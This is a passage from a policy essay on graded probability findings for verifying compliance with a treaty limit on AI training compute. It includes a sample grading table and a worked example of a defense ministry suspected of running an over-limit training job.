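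The most serious objection is that a government could use a low grade as a pretext. It could quote "possible violation" from an official report and leave out that the report put the probability at 8 percent. Even careful wording can be lost in a headline, as when the OPCW announced the 2018 report on Ltamenah by saying that the report "confirms" the use of sarin. A treaty can limit the damage by specifying which responses each grade permits. A government determined to act could still do so, but it would have to break the treaty openly instead of claiming to enforce it.

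Grades can also leave compliant states under permanent suspicion. If each of 500 compliant data centers has a 1 percent chance per month of receiving the lowest grade, there will be five new cases a month on average. If each grade lasts six months, about 30 compliant sites will be under suspicion at any time, but if it lapses after a week, only about one will. A category like "still under evaluation" needs a deadline, as the IAEA's record shows. The IAEA had 62 states in that category for 2023, 61 for 2024 and 63 for 2025, although some states moved in or out.

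More grades also give diplomats more to bargain over. An ally of the accused might not dare to demand an acquittal but could press for "unlikely" instead of "roughly even chance". To limit this bargaining, each member of an expert panel could record a probability before any discussion, and the panel could publish the median and the range. The range would distinguish a panel split between 10 and 90 percent from one that agrees on 50. The panel should also publish the likelihood ratio it gives each piece of evidence, since governments start from different estimates.

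The last objection is that grades let assessors and governments avoid responsibility. An assessor who always answers "roughly even chance" is never badly wrong, and a government can cite the doubt as a reason to do nothing. Scoring assessors on their accuracy would discourage them from always giving that answer. If they put 100 cases at 70 percent, about 70 should turn out to be violations. The truth about real cases may never emerge, so inspectors could mix in test files from chips that both sides had secretly agreed to use for either training or permitted work.

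Each grade, including "not able to determine", needs a response with a deadline, to discourage governments from using doubt as an excuse not to act. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the IAEA Board's referral of Iran was its first in 20 years. The referral came 15 months after the Board's "not able to verify" finding. That would be far too slow for a training limit that an operator can break in a day.

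### A sample scale for training cases

The scale below is illustrative and does not come from any draft treaty. It grades only the claim that an operator carried out a training run above the legal limit. Breaches of record-keeping or declaration duties would need separate findings. The percentages follow from the illustrative error costs used earlier for queries, pauses, suspensions and destruction. Each grade also permits the responses in the rows above it.

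| Grade | Probability | Evidence required | Permitted responses | Expiry or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 1–5% | One reading or tip, checked for obvious faults | Query; request for specific records | Lapses after 7 days |
| Concern | 5–50% | A signal with a tested false alarm rate, or an anomaly the operator failed to explain | Five-day pause of the disputed chips; inspection | Lapses after 30 days |
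| Probable violation | 50–90% | Two independent kinds of evidence, one collected by inspectors | Longer stop; suspension of chip sales to the state | Review every 90 days; lapses after a year unless renewed |
| Established violation | Over 90% | As above, plus direct evidence such as an authenticated training log, after the accused has answered | Penalties; removal or destruction of chips | No expiry; reopened on new evidence |
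| Not able to determine | None given | A list of the access or records that inspectors lacked | Extra monitoring; slow connections between the disputed chips | Review every 30 days; ends when inspectors get what they need |

Both the probability and the kind of evidence have to meet the requirement. A single sensor could not establish a violation, even with a calculated probability of 95 percent, because one unnoticed fault could overturn the result. Requiring independent kinds of evidence is a rough way to make the grade reflect confidence as well as probability. A panel can give a grade and also report "not able to determine", since it may have some evidence but lack the records that would settle the case.

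Suppose the physics group works for a defense ministry and is using 2,000 H100s. At 50 percent efficiency, those chips would need about 5.8 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After a power alarm, the estimated probability of a forbidden run is 9 percent, so the grade is Concern, and the body pauses the chips one day into the job. If the job was training, it was about 17 percent complete. The ministry refuses both a site visit and a rerun in a sealed room.

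The invented refusal rates used earlier would raise the probability to 47 percent, but some panel members discount the refusals because secret work could explain them. If the five members' estimates are 10, 20, 35, 47 and 47 percent, the median is 35 percent and the grade remains Concern. "Not able to determine" also applies because the ministry is withholding access. When the five-day pause ends, the chips restart with slow connections. If the slow connections cut training efficiency to 5 percent, finishing a forbidden run would take another 48 days.

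The ministry could now try to wait 30 days for the grade to lapse. The table alone does not prevent this, so the treaty would have to pause the 30-day period for as long as an operator withholds what inspectors asked for. Suppose an engineer then reports seeing a model being trained, and the panel judges such a report five times as likely if there was a violation as if there was not. The median rises to about 73 percent. If the engineer did not know about the alarm, the panel has two independent kinds of evidence and can move the case to Probable violation. The body can then suspend chip sales but cannot destroy anything.

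The scale works less well if the ministry is innocent. The engineer may have mistaken a weapons simulation for training, and the simulation may need fast connections. The ministry could end the restrictions by accepting the sealed-room rerun or by moving its work to chips unsuited to training. If it can do neither without exposing a secret, it will lose months of lawful work because of a charge that the panel gives a 27 percent chance of being false.

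The other weakness is that the panel could act too slowly. On 10,000 chips the same run would take 28 hours, so a panel that needed a day to agree on Concern would pause a job that was almost finished. An alarm that met the tested standard would therefore have to trigger the first pause automatically, and the panel would decide afterward whether to keep it in place.
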